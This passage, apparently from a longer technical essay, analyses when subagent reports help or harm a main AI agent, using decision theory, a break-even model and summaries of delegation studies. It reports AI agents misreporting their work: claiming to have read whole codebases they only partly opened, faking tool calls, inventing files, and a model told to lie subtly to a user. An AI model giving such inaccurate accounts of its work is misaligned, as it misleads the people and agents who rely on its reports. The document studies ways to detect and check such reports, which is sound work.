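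The agents can't undo some of the consequences. Putting `charge_v1` back may fix the next night's refunds, but the shop still has to find the customers whose refunds failed and pay them.

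## When a misleading subagent is worse than none

The subagent's report left the online shop worse off than no report would have. If the main agent had never asked for a search, it would have searched the 40 files itself or left `charge_v1` alone, and the refunds would probably have gone through. This is a little surprising, because the main agent could have ignored the report, and a message that its reader can ignore shouldn't do any harm. Decision theory makes this argument precise, and the conditions it depends on show when a subagent can do more harm than good.

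### Why free information shouldn't hurt

According to a well-known theorem, free information never lowers the payoff that an ideal reasoner can expect from a decision. An ideal reasoner has a probability for everything relevant to the decision, updates those probabilities correctly, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) traces the theorem to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson. David Blackwell extended the result in 1951, and philosophers of science mostly know it from a 1967 paper by I. J. Good.

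Suppose a main agent will receive one of several possible reports *r* about the state of the code *s*, and must then choose an action *x* with payoff *u*(*x*, *s*). The theorem states that:

Σᵣ maxₓ Σₛ P(*s*, *r*) · *u*(*x*, *s*) ≥ maxₓ Σᵣ Σₛ P(*s*, *r*) · *u*(*x*, *s*)

On the left, the main agent picks the best action given the report, while on the right it picks one action without reading anything. The left side can't be smaller, because the main agent could always ignore the report and take the action it would have picked without it.

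The report doesn't have to be reliable. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives the example of a racing tip, where the listener only needs some opinion about how often the tipster is right. In the shop, suppose the main agent thinks there is a 70% chance that `charge_v1` is unused. Deleting an unused function gains 1 point, deleting one still in use loses 5, and leaving it alone scores 0. Without a report, deletion has an expected value of 0.7 − (0.3 × 5) = −0.8, so the main agent leaves the function alone.

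Now suppose the main agent has a subagent that always writes "no remaining uses" when the function is unused, but also writes it 10% of the time when the function is in use. A main agent that deletes only after reading this message can expect 0.7 − (0.3 × 0.1 × 5) = 0.55 points. If the subagent misses a use 60% of the time, the same policy averages −0.2. A main agent that knows the rate is 60% will ignore the report and get 0, as it would have without the subagent. One that thinks the rate is 10% will delete the function whenever it reads the message, expecting 0.55 points but averaging −0.2.

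The guarantee holds only on average, so a single decision can still turn out badly. In Pettigrew's example, someone learns that the weather is either sunny or windy and goes outside. It turns out to be windy, and they would have been happier indoors. What they learned was true, and going out was the right choice given what they knew. Similarly, a main agent that weighs its reports perfectly will still sometimes delete a function it should have kept.

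### How a report can still do harm

The theorem assumes that whatever the reasoner learns is true. A main agent can meet this condition by learning only that "the subagent wrote that there are no remaining uses", which is true even if the function is in use. If it adds "there are no remaining uses" to its beliefs, the guarantee no longer holds. Pettigrew gives the extreme case of someone who will always learn the opposite of the truth about whether it will rain, and who would often do better not to ask. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work that lists taking a signal at face value among the ways the theorem can fail.

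Uncertainty about a report does no harm by itself. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) proves the same result for a reasoner that updates on uncertain information. A report does harm when the main agent trusts it more than the subagent's track record justifies. The main agent rarely has that record, because it works with most subagents only once and seldom finds out which of their reports were false.

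The information also has to be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that getting it takes no money or time and leads to no missed opportunities. Delegation can break all three conditions. The missed opportunity matters most here. A main agent that searches the files and also reads a subagent's report has only gained information. But main agents usually delegate to avoid searching, so the report replaces whatever they would have found themselves.

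Hosiasson also proved that if two sources take the same effort to consult, and one contains everything in the other and more, the fuller source is worth at least as much. A subagent's transcript contains its report, so an ideal main agent would read the transcript if doing so didn't fill its context.

Finally, the theorem assumes that gathering the information doesn't change anything the decision depends on. A subagent that only reads files satisfies this, but one that can edit them may not.

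### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how these conditions combine. It compares a main agent that does a job itself with one that delegates it and falls back on its own work when the report is no use. It has five quantities:

- *a* is the chance that the main agent gets the right answer alone.
- *c* is the chance that the subagent's report is correct.
- *v* is the chance that the report is openly inconclusive.
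- *h* is the chance that the report is false but plausible.
- *d* is the chance that the main agent catches a false report.

Every report is correct, inconclusive or false, so *c* + *v* + *h* = 1. The main agent accepts all correct reports. After an inconclusive report or a false one it has caught, it does the job itself and succeeds with probability *a*. If it accepts a false report, it fails. Its accuracy with delegation is therefore:

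*c* + *a*(*v* + *hd*)

Delegation helps if this is greater than *a*. Writing *a* as *a*(*c* + *v* + *h*) and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves:

*c*(1 − *a*) > *a* · *h*(1 − *d*)

The left side is the chance that the subagent is right when the main agent would have been wrong. The right side is the chance that the main agent accepts a false report on a job it would have got right. Inconclusive reports don't affect the comparison, because they don't change the main agent's answer.

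Suppose the main agent alone is right 80% of the time, and the subagent's reports are correct 70% of the time, inconclusive 10% and false 20%.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
| :- | :- |
| The main agent works alone | 0.80 |
| It delegates and accepts every false report | 0.78 |
| It delegates and catches half of the false reports | 0.86 |
| It delegates, and the subagent writes "I could not tell" instead of every false report | 0.94 |

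The subagent finds the right answer equally often in all three delegated cases, but replacing its false reports with admissions of failure raises accuracy from 0.78 to 0.94. A subagent that is less accurate than the main agent can still be useful, as long as the main agent can tell when the subagent has failed.

Delegation is harder to justify when the main agent is already good at the job. With the same subagent, the share of false reports that the main agent must catch rises quickly:

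| Main agent's accuracy alone | Accuracy if it delegates and catches nothing | False reports it must catch to break even | The same, if an accepted false report costs five times an ordinary failure |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 50% | 75% | None | 61% |
| 80% | 78% | 12.5% | 85% |
| 90% | 79% | 61% | 93% |
| 95% | 79.5% | 82% | 96% |

The last column weights failures by how bad they are. If the main agent fails on its own, it may leave the function in place. If it accepts a false report, it may delete the function and tell other subagents that it was unused. If an ordinary failure counts as a loss of 1 and an accepted false report as a loss of 5, a main agent that is right 80% of the time alone has an expected loss of 0.20. If it delegates and catches half of the false reports, it accepts a false report in 10% of jobs, for an expected loss of 0.50 from these reports. Its own failures after unusable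 reports add 0.04, for a total of 0.54. Delegating raises its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86 but nearly triples its expected loss.

At that catch rate, delegation is worse than working alone once an accepted false report does more than 1.6 times as much harm as an ordinary failure. This assumes that the main agent's own failures are all ordinary ones, but it may also misread a file and confidently delete the function. If every failure has a loss of 5, the expected loss is 1.0 when the main agent works alone and 0.7 when it delegates, so delegation is better again.

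### What the model leaves out

The numbers are invented, and the model favors delegation in several ways. It leaves out the time and tokens spent on useless reports. It also assumes that the main agent is as likely to succeed on jobs the subagent failed as on any others, but those jobs are probably harder than average. If the main agent gets only half of them right, catching half of the false reports gives an accuracy of 0.80, no better than working alone.

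The model also leaves out the chance that the main agent rejects a correct report, but this has less effect on accuracy. If the main agent in the example wrongly rejects one correct report in ten and does the job itself, its accuracy falls only from 0.86 to about 0.85, and the larger drawback is the repeated work.

A vague report can count as either inconclusive or false in the model, depending on how the main agent reads it. Suppose a subagent reports that "the function looks mostly unused." The report is inconclusive if the main agent goes on to search the remaining files, but it works as a false report if it leads the main agent to delete a function that is still in use.

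### Web searches that got worse with subagents

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) compared a main agent working alone with one that delegated, on tasks that should suit subagents. Each question asked for several unrelated facts: the release years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, the economic growth rates of four countries, or the launch years of four products. The main agent could give each item to a separate subagent, and no subagent needed to know what the others had found.

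They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four set-ups. In one, the model had no tools. In another, a single agent searched the web itself. In the other two, a main agent couldn't search but could send items to subagents running the same model, and it saw only their final answers. Under forced delegation it had to send every item, while under optional delegation it could answer from memory if it thought it knew the answer.

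Half of the tests used facts from before the models' training data ended, which they might remember, and half used more recent facts.

| Set-up | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on recent facts |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

These figures measure the main agent's final answers, not how often the subagents' reports were false. Forced delegation did worse than a single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, topic and period, and better in 10. Optional delegation did worse in 22 and better in 7. Both set-ups usually did worse even though they were allowed up to twice as many searches and page visits in total.

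The largest fall was GPT-5's on recent growth rates, from 0.89 when it searched alone to 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. The Qwen model, the weakest when working alone, did better with forced delegation in six of its eight tests, by as much as 25 percentage points on recent products. This fits the break-even model, in which an agent that often fails alone has more to gain. But gpt-oss-120b, which was also weaker than GPT-5 when working alone, lost accuracy with delegation in nearly every test. Some of the tests were small, with only 12 questions about recent Nobel prizes and 20 about recent books.

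The design makes delegation look worse than it might in Claude Code or Codex, because the main agent had no search tool and couldn't do the job itself after a bad report. It could only ask another subagent or rely on its memory, which was almost useless for recent facts. In the model, the fallback's value was therefore close to zero, so delegation could help only if the subagents were right more often than a single agent. The researchers also told subagents to search only if they weren't sure of the answer, which discouraged searching slightly more than the single agent's instructions did.

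### What went wrong between the agents

Some of the errors began in the main agent's brief. When GPT-5 had to find the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it asked its subagent about a Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song. For *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, GPT-5 asked for "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The novel appeared in the subagent's search results three times, but the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 used that answer.

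GPT-5 often added a guess about what kind of work a title was. These guesses were usually right for older books, but only 4% to 6% were right for recent ones. The questions contributed to this mistake, partly because they apparently listed titles without saying that they were books. Single agents also guessed wrong, but they could see their guess beside the search results and revise it. Banning such additions would also exclude helpful ones, such as the name of the author of *Sebring*, which helped a subagent find the right book.

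Other information never reached the main agent. When a website refused access, an agent working alone saw the error and could try another site, but a main agent learned about it only if the subagent mentioned it. In one search for growth rates, the main agent sent a subagent to the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The subagent didn't report this, and the main agent's further requests failed for the same reason.

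| | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Page visits that a site refused | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Items answered correctly after a refusal | 73% | 54% | 52% |

The gap in the second row may partly reflect which items ran into refusals, so it doesn't prove that missing error messages caused the wrong answers. Stojanovska and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by telling subagents to report every page they couldn't open. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates rose from 0.35 to 0.44 with forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 with optional delegation, still far below the 0.89 it scored working alone. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64 with forced delegation and from 0.70 to 0.62 with optional delegation.

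Main agents also rejected some correct reports. A subagent running gpt-oss-120b correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the main agent recalled the year as 2022 and wrote, "Subagent is wrong." Main agents challenged correct answers in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. More often, they sent out the same item again after receiving a correct answer (6.4% of cases for older facts and 8.8% for recent ones). This wasted searches but didn't necessarily change the final answer.

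Letting the main agent choose whether to delegate didn't solve the problem either. Main agents then answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly. For example, gpt-oss-120b dated *The Room on Rue Amélie* to 2021 and named the wrong author. When it had to delegate, its subagent found the correct year, 2018.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better briefs. Stojanovska and colleagues also told agents not to repeat equivalent searches, but this barely changed how often the agents did so. They suggest training may work better than instructions, but didn't test this.

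### A misleading assistant that still helped

An older experiment shows that whether a misleading assistant is worse than none depends on what the model it advises could do alone. In *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024), one model answered multiple-choice questions about a story that it could see only in part or not at all. It could ask up to five questions of an assistant, GPT-4, which had the story. The first model stood in for a human user, but it was in much the same position as a main agent that has delegated the reading.

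The assistant was truthful, was told to lie subtly, or was given a wrong answer that it took to be correct. The table gives the results when the user was also GPT-4.

| What the user could read | No assistant | Truthful assistant | Assistant told to lie | Assistant given a wrong answer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing | 31% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| A summary | 37% | 87.4% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
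| An excerpt | 43% | 85.2% | 81.6% | 70.0% |

The user was up to 23 points less accurate with the assistant that had the wrong answer than with a truthful one. But the user still did far better than alone, probably because the assistant also passed on true details from the story. Hou and colleagues told the assistant to give hints instead of naming the answer, which left the user some room to reach a different conclusion.

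In this experiment the user was wrong most of the time without help, so it had little accuracy to lose. A main agent that can open the files has a much better alternative to relying on a subagent. If GPT-4 could have read the whole story, it might have scored above 70% on its own, and the same assistant would then have been worse than none. Hou and colleagues didn't test this.

### Tasks where delegation helps

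Recent comparisons on longer tasks suggest that the structure of the work matters as much as the main agent's ability. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent a run as a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it depends on. A step depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier one from the context would make the later action noticeably worse. They call a link a bridge edge if it is the only connection between two parts of the graph, and argue that a main agent should delegate at these links because little information has to cross them.

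A short report is enough when a subagent searches 40 files for a function name, because the main agent needs only a list of uses and of any files left unread. It usually isn't enough when a subagent rewrites a shop's payment code, because each change depends on many details of earlier ones.

Yuan and colleagues tested three existing ways of dividing work among agents and their own method, SAIGE, which starts subagents only where it predicts a bridge edge. The scores below are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

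| Benchmark | Single agent | SAIGE | Three other methods |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 75.5 | 67.5–71.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole code repository) | 48.7 | 49.2 | 41.0–47.4 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 55.2 | 48.4–54.4 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday assistant tasks) | 53.6 | 71.8 | 52.7–65.9 |

Most of the delegating methods beat a single agent on research and everyday tasks but lost to it on programming. GPT-5.6 Luna showed a similar pattern. The single agent's ability doesn't explain the difference. As a single agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about as low on NL2Repo as on the research reports, yet the three other methods helped only with the research, and not in every case. In terms of the break-even model, a subagent is probably less likely to return a correct result when its part of the job depends heavily on the rest.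 These scores measure the finished work, so they don't show how much of the loss came from misleading reports. Yuan and colleagues also found that adding agents, or letting subagents start their own, didn't reliably help.

Large reading jobs are another good case for delegation. In OverclaimBench, main agents covered more files and reported more planted defects when they had to use subagents. Without that requirement, they often stopped reading early.

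*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recent models on 166 office-style tasks, such as preparing a presentation from research papers. Delegation made most of the open-weight models faster and more successful, though usually at a higher cost. It made the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, slower, more expensive and less successful. Only Kimi K3 improved on all three measures.

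Stronger models may gain less from subagents, as in the break-even model. Kim and colleagues, cited by Stojanovska and colleagues, likewise found that the benefit of coordination depends on the task and the model's ability. But two closed models are too few to confirm this, and Ding and colleagues ran every model in a harness based on Kimi Code, which may suit some models better than others.

Ding and colleagues had also marked 77 of the 166 tasks as ones a single agent could already do efficiently. On those tasks, a main agent can gain little from subagents even when their reports are accurate, and running them still uses compute.

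## What a subagent should be made to return

In the break-even model, delegation worked much better when the subagent admitted failure instead of sending a false report. A main agent can make such admissions easier by asking for them in the brief. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), about the company's web-research feature, every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When the main agent wrote only a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

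A required format helps because it makes omissions easier to notice. In free prose, a subagent that skipped nine files can leave them out of its report. If the brief requires a list of files it didn't search, the subagent has to name them, leave a visible blank or make a false statement that the transcript contradicts.

### A complete report on the 40 files

Suppose the main agent in the online shop explains that it wants to delete `charge_v1` and lists the fields it needs. The subagent still gets through only 31 files, but now its report looks like this:

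| Field | Content | Written by |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Status | Partly done. | Subagent |
| Answer | No calls to `charge_v1` in the 31 files I searched. I can't tell whether the function is unused. | Subagent |
| Covered | The 31 files outside `jobs/`, searched for the exact text `charge_v1`. | Subagent |
| Not covered | The nine scripts in `jobs/`. Any function name that the code builds while it runs. | Subagent |
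| Evidence | `cart.py`, line 12: `# charge_v1 rounded down here`. `checkout.py`, line 88: `charge_v2(order.total)`. No other match for `charge_v1` except its definition. | Subagent |
| Failed attempts | A search of the whole folder timed out before it reached `jobs/`. I then opened files one at a time until I ran out of steps. | Subagent |
| Inference | Checkout has probably moved to `charge_v2`. I based this on line 88 and didn't check the project's history. | Subagent |
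| Run record | 31 of 40 files opened. One command timed out. Run ended at the step limit. | Harness |

The main agent can see that it shouldn't delete the function yet, and that its next brief should ask a subagent to search the nine scripts and look for names that the code assembles.

### What each field exposes

The answer field exposes vague replies such as "mostly unused", but a subagent can also answer too firmly. It might write "the function is unused" when it only found "no calls in the 31 files I searched", so the brief should ask for any limits on the answer in the same sentence. The main agent will probably copy the answer into its plan and may leave out a limit given in another field.

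Undisclosed gaps should show up in the two coverage fields, but a model can fill these in with convincing false claims. Smyth and colleagues describe a security audit in which Claude Fable 5 told the user it had read "the full service source", roughly 2,300 lines in about 100 files, and listed parts including the login code, the database layer and the payment clients. It had opened 41 of the files. Three of the four files with planted defects were among those it never opened, and it reported none of the defects. If the form had asked for unopened files by name, the model could still have written "none", but that would have been quick to check. A subagent searching the web can't give a total like "31 of 40", so it should list its queries and the pages it couldn't open.

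Requiring a subagent to give exact locations for its evidence makes fabrication harder. Teaching slides from UT Austin include a sample brief that requires a subagent to return the cause of a bug, "file:line evidence" and one minimal fix. The main agent can then open the cited line instead of searching the project again. A subagent can still invent a quotation, or quote a real line that doesn't support its claim, like the code-checker output behind the "All clean" report. It is harder to document that a call doesn't exist, since no single line shows this. The best evidence is the exact search command and its output, which let the main agent judge whether the search could have found a call.

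A list of failed attempts stops the main agent from sending another subagent to repeat them. Some handoff formats deliberately leave this list out. One in *After the Fix* (2026) asks for at most 350 words on accepted results, important names and decisive actions, and excludes earlier failures. Adding a field for failures may not help, because a subagent can write "none". In the web-search tests, asking for a report of blocked pages helped one model but not another.

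Marking inferences separates what a subagent saw from what it concluded. Without these marks, the main agent can easily treat "checkout has probably moved to `charge_v2`" as a fact when it plans. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of coding agents, attaches a confidence value and the supporting log entries to every inferred link. In an ordinary report, the subagent decides what counts as an inference, so it can present a guess as an observation. It can also mark everything as uncertain, which keeps it from being wrong but doesn't help the main agent decide.

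The status field needs more options than "done" and "failed". In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), an agent that runs out of time returns the findings it can support and notes any remaining gaps. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) includes an explicit way to abstain, with reasons such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. A high rate of abstention can reveal missing tools or unclear instructions. A subagent can still write "done" too early, or write "could not tell" to avoid a tedious search. An unwarranted "could not tell" is usually safer, but the main agent still has to do the work or delegate it again.

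### A test without the evidence

Feng and colleagues tested a form with some of these fields in PORCHESTRA, their system that lets subagents pause and ask for changes. Each message to the main agent contains a status, a request and evidence. The main agent can then change the task, context, tools or step budget, and the same subagent continues with its history intact. When they removed tools at random during runs, the system recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps.

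In one run, a subagent had to find Greenland's 2020 population as Wikipedia gave it on 1 January 2021, rounded to the nearest thousand. It found figures for 2022, 2024 and 2025, all of which round to 57,000. It reported that the 2020 figure was unresolved, rather than returning one of these, and asked for access to older versions of the page. The main agent gave it a tool for running code, and the subagent then found 56,081, which rounds to the correct answer of 56,000.

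For web research, PORCHESTRA's instructions require the subagent to quote tool output word for word in the evidence field, without adding conclusions. If there is nothing to quote, the subagent must write "No tool output available." Without an option like this, a strict format can leave the subagent no way to report a failure.

Feng and colleagues then removed one part of the message at a time and tested the system on 128 tasks involving simulated email, calendars and other applications. Success fell each time, and most when they removed the evidence. They averaged two runs for each version and plotted the drops without stating their sizes, but in a related test where the main agent could no longer change a subagent's task during the run, success fell by 10.2 percentage points.

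Their explanation is that the main agent needs tool output to judge whether a report is reliable. But in these tasks the evidence field also contained exact identifiers, times and message texts, so removing it may have lowered task success because the main agent lost data it needed for the next step. The closing report has the same three parts as a message sent partway through, and the test didn't separate their effects. The test also measured task success, not the number of false reports, so it supports asking for evidence but doesn't show that this makes subagents report more honestly.

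### Keeping the report short

The sample report takes up perhaps 300 tokens, while "no remaining uses" takes only a few. Twenty such reports would add about 6,000 tokens to the main agent's context, which is significant but far less than the tens of thousands that a single raw transcript added in Garg's session. Long quotations are a bigger problem than the report's fields, since one pasted test log could be longer than all twenty reports.

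More communication doesn't necessarily make a task more expensive. In PORCHESTRA, messages between agents made up about 35% of the cost on web research (a partly estimated figure) and 9% on the simulated applications. Total cost was still lower than that of the cheaper of two rival systems, by 11% on web research and 36% on the simulated applications. Feng and colleagues attribute the saving partly to subagents wasting fewer steps with the wrong tools. A form that subagents fill in only at the end wouldn't produce that saving.

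A subagent can also save long outputs in external storage and return a short reference to them. Anthropic recommends this for code, reports and charts in its 2025 account of a multi-agent system. It keeps long outputs out of the main agent's context and avoids losing details each time an agent retells a result.

If a search command writes its output directly to `search.log`, the main agent can read what the command returned. A `findings.md` file containing the subagent's own account is just a longer report, and saving it in a file doesn't make it true. An agent may also have made up the file, as some did in the broken-tool experiments, so a reference to a file should record which command or agent produced it.

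After the research was finished, a separate agent in Anthropic's system searched the collected documents for passages to cite. This can show that a source supports a claim, but not that the subagent got the claim from that source. Recording the source during the search would preserve where the claim came from.

If the main agent opens every saved file, it uses up most of the context that delegating freed. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a compromise in which the harness keeps the full evidence in an archive and adds to the agent's context only what the current decision needs, within a fixed budget. If a later failure casts doubt on finished work, the harness brings back the evidence behind that work. In the shop, the full list of searched files could stay in the archive unless a refund failed.

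### Let the harness fill in what it can

A completed form can make a bad report look careful. Fable 5's list of modules had this effect, although Fable 5 was writing to a user and no form required the list. No one seems to have directly tested whether main agents trust a completed form more than loose prose. They might, since some strong models in Wang and Mannby's simulations readily believed false documents.

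The harness can limit this problem by filling in some fields itself. It runs the tools, so it can record which files the subagent opened, which commands failed and whether the run hit a limit. It can also insert a command's exact output when the subagent gives the command's log number, which prevents the subagent from inventing a quotation. The subagent could still choose output that doesn't support its claim.

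*Handoff Debt* (2026), a paper on one coding agent taking over from another, includes a sample handoff divided in this way. One part lists the changed files, the last test command and its result, all taken from the recorded state of the work. A separate part contains the first agent's notes on the problem, the remaining uncertainty and the next step. The successor can see that a test failed even if the notes are optimistic.

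*StrokeGuard* (2026), a system that helps assess possible strokes before a patient reaches hospital, uses a fixed template to build the handoff report from its own records. The report gives the source of each conclusion and shows whether the system had to use a fallback. A clinician can therefore tell an abnormality found on video from one based on text after the video failed, even though both carry the same label.

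Logs need careful definitions too. A subagent that "opened 31 files" may not have read all of them closely. If it had searched all 40 with one command, a count of opened files would understate how much it searched. The log should therefore record searches separately from file reads and list the folders each search covered.

The subagent still has to judge whether the search was suitable, what the results mean and whether the function is safe to delete, because the harness can't. The main agent therefore needs to know whether each field came from the harness or the subagent. If the subagent claims to have searched all 40 files but the harness recorded searches of only 31, the main agent can see the conflict without opening the code.

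A report with separate fields still needs to be checked. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), which studies the instructions that a main agent sends out, treats structure and checking as separate measures. One version of its handoff has required fields but no check. Another adds a model that compares the handoff with the proposed decision and can ask for one repair. If the model still finds a problem after the repair, the system makes no decision.

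### From a claim to the work behind it

Even with a complete log of the subagent's work, the main agent may have to search for the entry behind a particular claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links claims to their log entries. The tool runs alongside an ordinary Codex session and arranges the record as a three-layer graph.

The bottom layer contains messages, tool calls and results, which ordinary code extracts from the transcript. A model then groups these into units, such as a command with its output or a changed file, and groups the units into phases, such as inspecting the code, making an edit or testing it. Labelled links show how the pieces relate. For example, "supports" links a finding to the claim it justifies, and "checked_by" links a change to the test that checked it. A reader can start with "tests pass" and follow the links back to the tests.

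In one case study, GPT-5.5 added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The final status mentioned one passing test run, but the record contained two. The first tested whether a path visited the required points in order. The agent then looked at what should happen if a point was missing, changed the code and tested that case. In another session, on air-quality data, the record linked a failed first attempt at the analysis to its later repair. A failed-attempts field could be filled in from this sort of record without relying on the subagent's memory.

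Only the bottom layer is a direct record. A model infers the grouping and links above it, and Kim and colleagues warn that these can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A mistaken "supports" link could make an unsupported claim look well grounded, so the tool keeps the original records available. Kim and colleagues built it for human reviewers and present two case studies, but they didn't measure whether it helps people catch more errors. A main agent might use the same links to inspect one claim without loading the whole transcript, but the case studies didn't test this.

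## How to check a report before acting on it

A claim that comes with its log entry is easier to check, but the main agent, or the harness on its behalf, still has to check it. Either can compare the report with the tool log, the sources the subagent cites, the real state of the system, a second agent's answer, or the rest of the report. A grounded check compares a claim with the original source or the real state of the system, so it doesn't depend on another agent's opinion.

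Suppose the subagent in the online shop sends the precise report that leaves out the gap: "No calls to `charge_v1`. Checkout uses `charge_v2` (`checkout.py`, line 88)."

| Compare the report with | What the main agent does | What it finds | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The tool log | Subtracts the files the subagent opened from the 40 in the brief | Nine unopened scripts in `jobs/` | Almost nothing if the harness does it in code |
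| The cited source | Opens line 88 of `checkout.py` | The line is there, so nothing looks wrong | One file read |
| The real state of the system | Searches `jobs/` for `charge_v1` | The refund script's call | One command |
| A second agent | Asks another subagent whether the function is unused | The call, but only if the second subagent searches `jobs/` | A whole new run |
| The rest of the report | Looks for contradictions | Nothing, because the report is consistent | A moment's reading |

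The main agent can use the log to decide where to search, then search to find out what is there. Opening line 88 can only confirm something the subagent chose to cite, even though it feels like careful checking.

The main agent could have run this search itself. But most delegated work has no one-line check, so the other comparisons matter.

### Comparing a report with the log

The harness first collects every tool call and result from the subagent and from any subagents it started. Smyth and colleagues had to merge these records because coding tools store subagents' sessions separately. The harness should then count only text returned from the files, since an agent that lists a folder can see 40 file names without reading any of the files.

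Comparing a report with the log can reveal skipped files, tests that never ran and invented results, but it is less effective at showing how carefully the agent worked. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs where the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when their context had included all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when any of those lines were missing. A harness that counts lines as well as files would therefore catch more incomplete reads.

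Comparing a subagent's report with its log won't catch an honest mistake. The log also has to come from the harness, because an agent that can write to its own transcript can fake tool calls, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

Ordinary code can count files, but most claims take some judgment to check. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, a user wanted dropdown menus for choosing a domain. The agent updated one form, the build passed, and it reported "All changes are in place". But the same page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, which still used text boxes. Every action in the log was real, so a checker had to notice that those actions didn't complete all the changes the agent claimed.

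### How well a model can do the comparison

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to make this kind of judgment about agents' reports to users. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report and the log up to the time of the report. It picks out the claims that the log could confirm or contradict and checks each one against it, using the researchers' categories of false report as a guide. It then returns a verdict on each claim, with the evidence and a reason.

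For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already labelled. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Same model with the short request |
| :- | :- | :- |
| False or unsupported claims it flagged | 421 of 484 (87.0%) | 289 of 484 (59.7%) |
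| Sound claims it flagged by mistake | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) |
| Share of its flags that were right | 90.9% | 78.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms into one score and gives equal weight to sound and unsound claims. The practical gain is easier to see in the share of claims that were false or unsupported. That share was 20.5% before the check, and it would drop to 3.3% of the remaining claims if a reader discarded everything FaithDetector flagged.

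In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", although the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the short request missed. In another report, an agent said that installing a package had created a certain file. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before and the installation normally creates it. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file after the installation. A main agent could resolve this kind of false alarm by listing the files.

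These results are good, but one author labelled the claims and another checked the labels, and Yang and colleagues say that their annotations may share errors with the detector. They also left out claims that they couldn't confirm or refute from the records. They leave testing FaithDetector on subagents' reports to future work. I expect it to transfer fairly well, because a subagent's log contains the same kinds of entry, but a very short report like "no remaining uses" contains few explicit claims to compare with the log.

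If the main agent did this comparison itself, it would have to load the subagent's log and would lose the context space that delegation saved. A separate checker can read the log in its own context and return only the flagged claims with the evidence for each, so the main agent opens a few log entries instead of hundreds.

### What 40 trials can show about opening the source

The log records what a subagent read, but not whether it was true. Wang and Mannby tested several defences against this problem in their experiments with false records, where a main agent relied on what a subagent had read. Few other studies have tested ways to check subagents' reports to a main agent.

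| Defence | Wrong answers | 95% interval for the true rate |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 15 of 40 | 23% to 54% |
| The subagent had to quote the original record | 3 of 40 | 2% to 20% |
| A warning that the store of files might be unreliable | 1 of 40 | 0% to 13% |
| The main agent had to read the record itself | 0 of 40 | 0% to 9% |

The intervals, calculated from the counts alone, give the error rates reasonably compatible with each result. Forty trials are enough to show that the defences helped, since a drop from 15 errors to three would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.0018). But they are too few to show which defence is best, because a difference between three errors and one could easily be luck (p = 0.63). If the true rates were 7.5% and 2.5%, researchers would need roughly 300 trials of each defence for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

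Wang and Mannby conclude that suspicion alone is enough, but their data don't support a claim that strong. They couldn't detect a difference between the effects of the warning and the quotation, but that doesn't show that the two work equally well. The false records also had visible flaws, such as a date that didn't fit, which a wary reader could find. A warning probably wouldn't help much against a subagent that skipped nine files and wrote a clean report about the other 31. The results also don't show how often a warning leads an agent to reject a sound record.

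Reading the record may not always work, because the zero in the last row is, on its own, compatible with an error rate of almost 9%. But the larger experiments also support reading the record, since Opus 5 failed only once in 180 runs when it read similar records itself.

To check a source, the main agent opens the file, page or record behind a claim and checks whether it supports the claim as worded. This catches invented quotations, lost qualifiers and real quotations that support a different point. It doesn't reveal what the subagent left out or whether the source is wrong. Checking a claim usually takes one file read or page visit, so the main agent can do it for the few claims its decision depends on.

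### Testing the system itself

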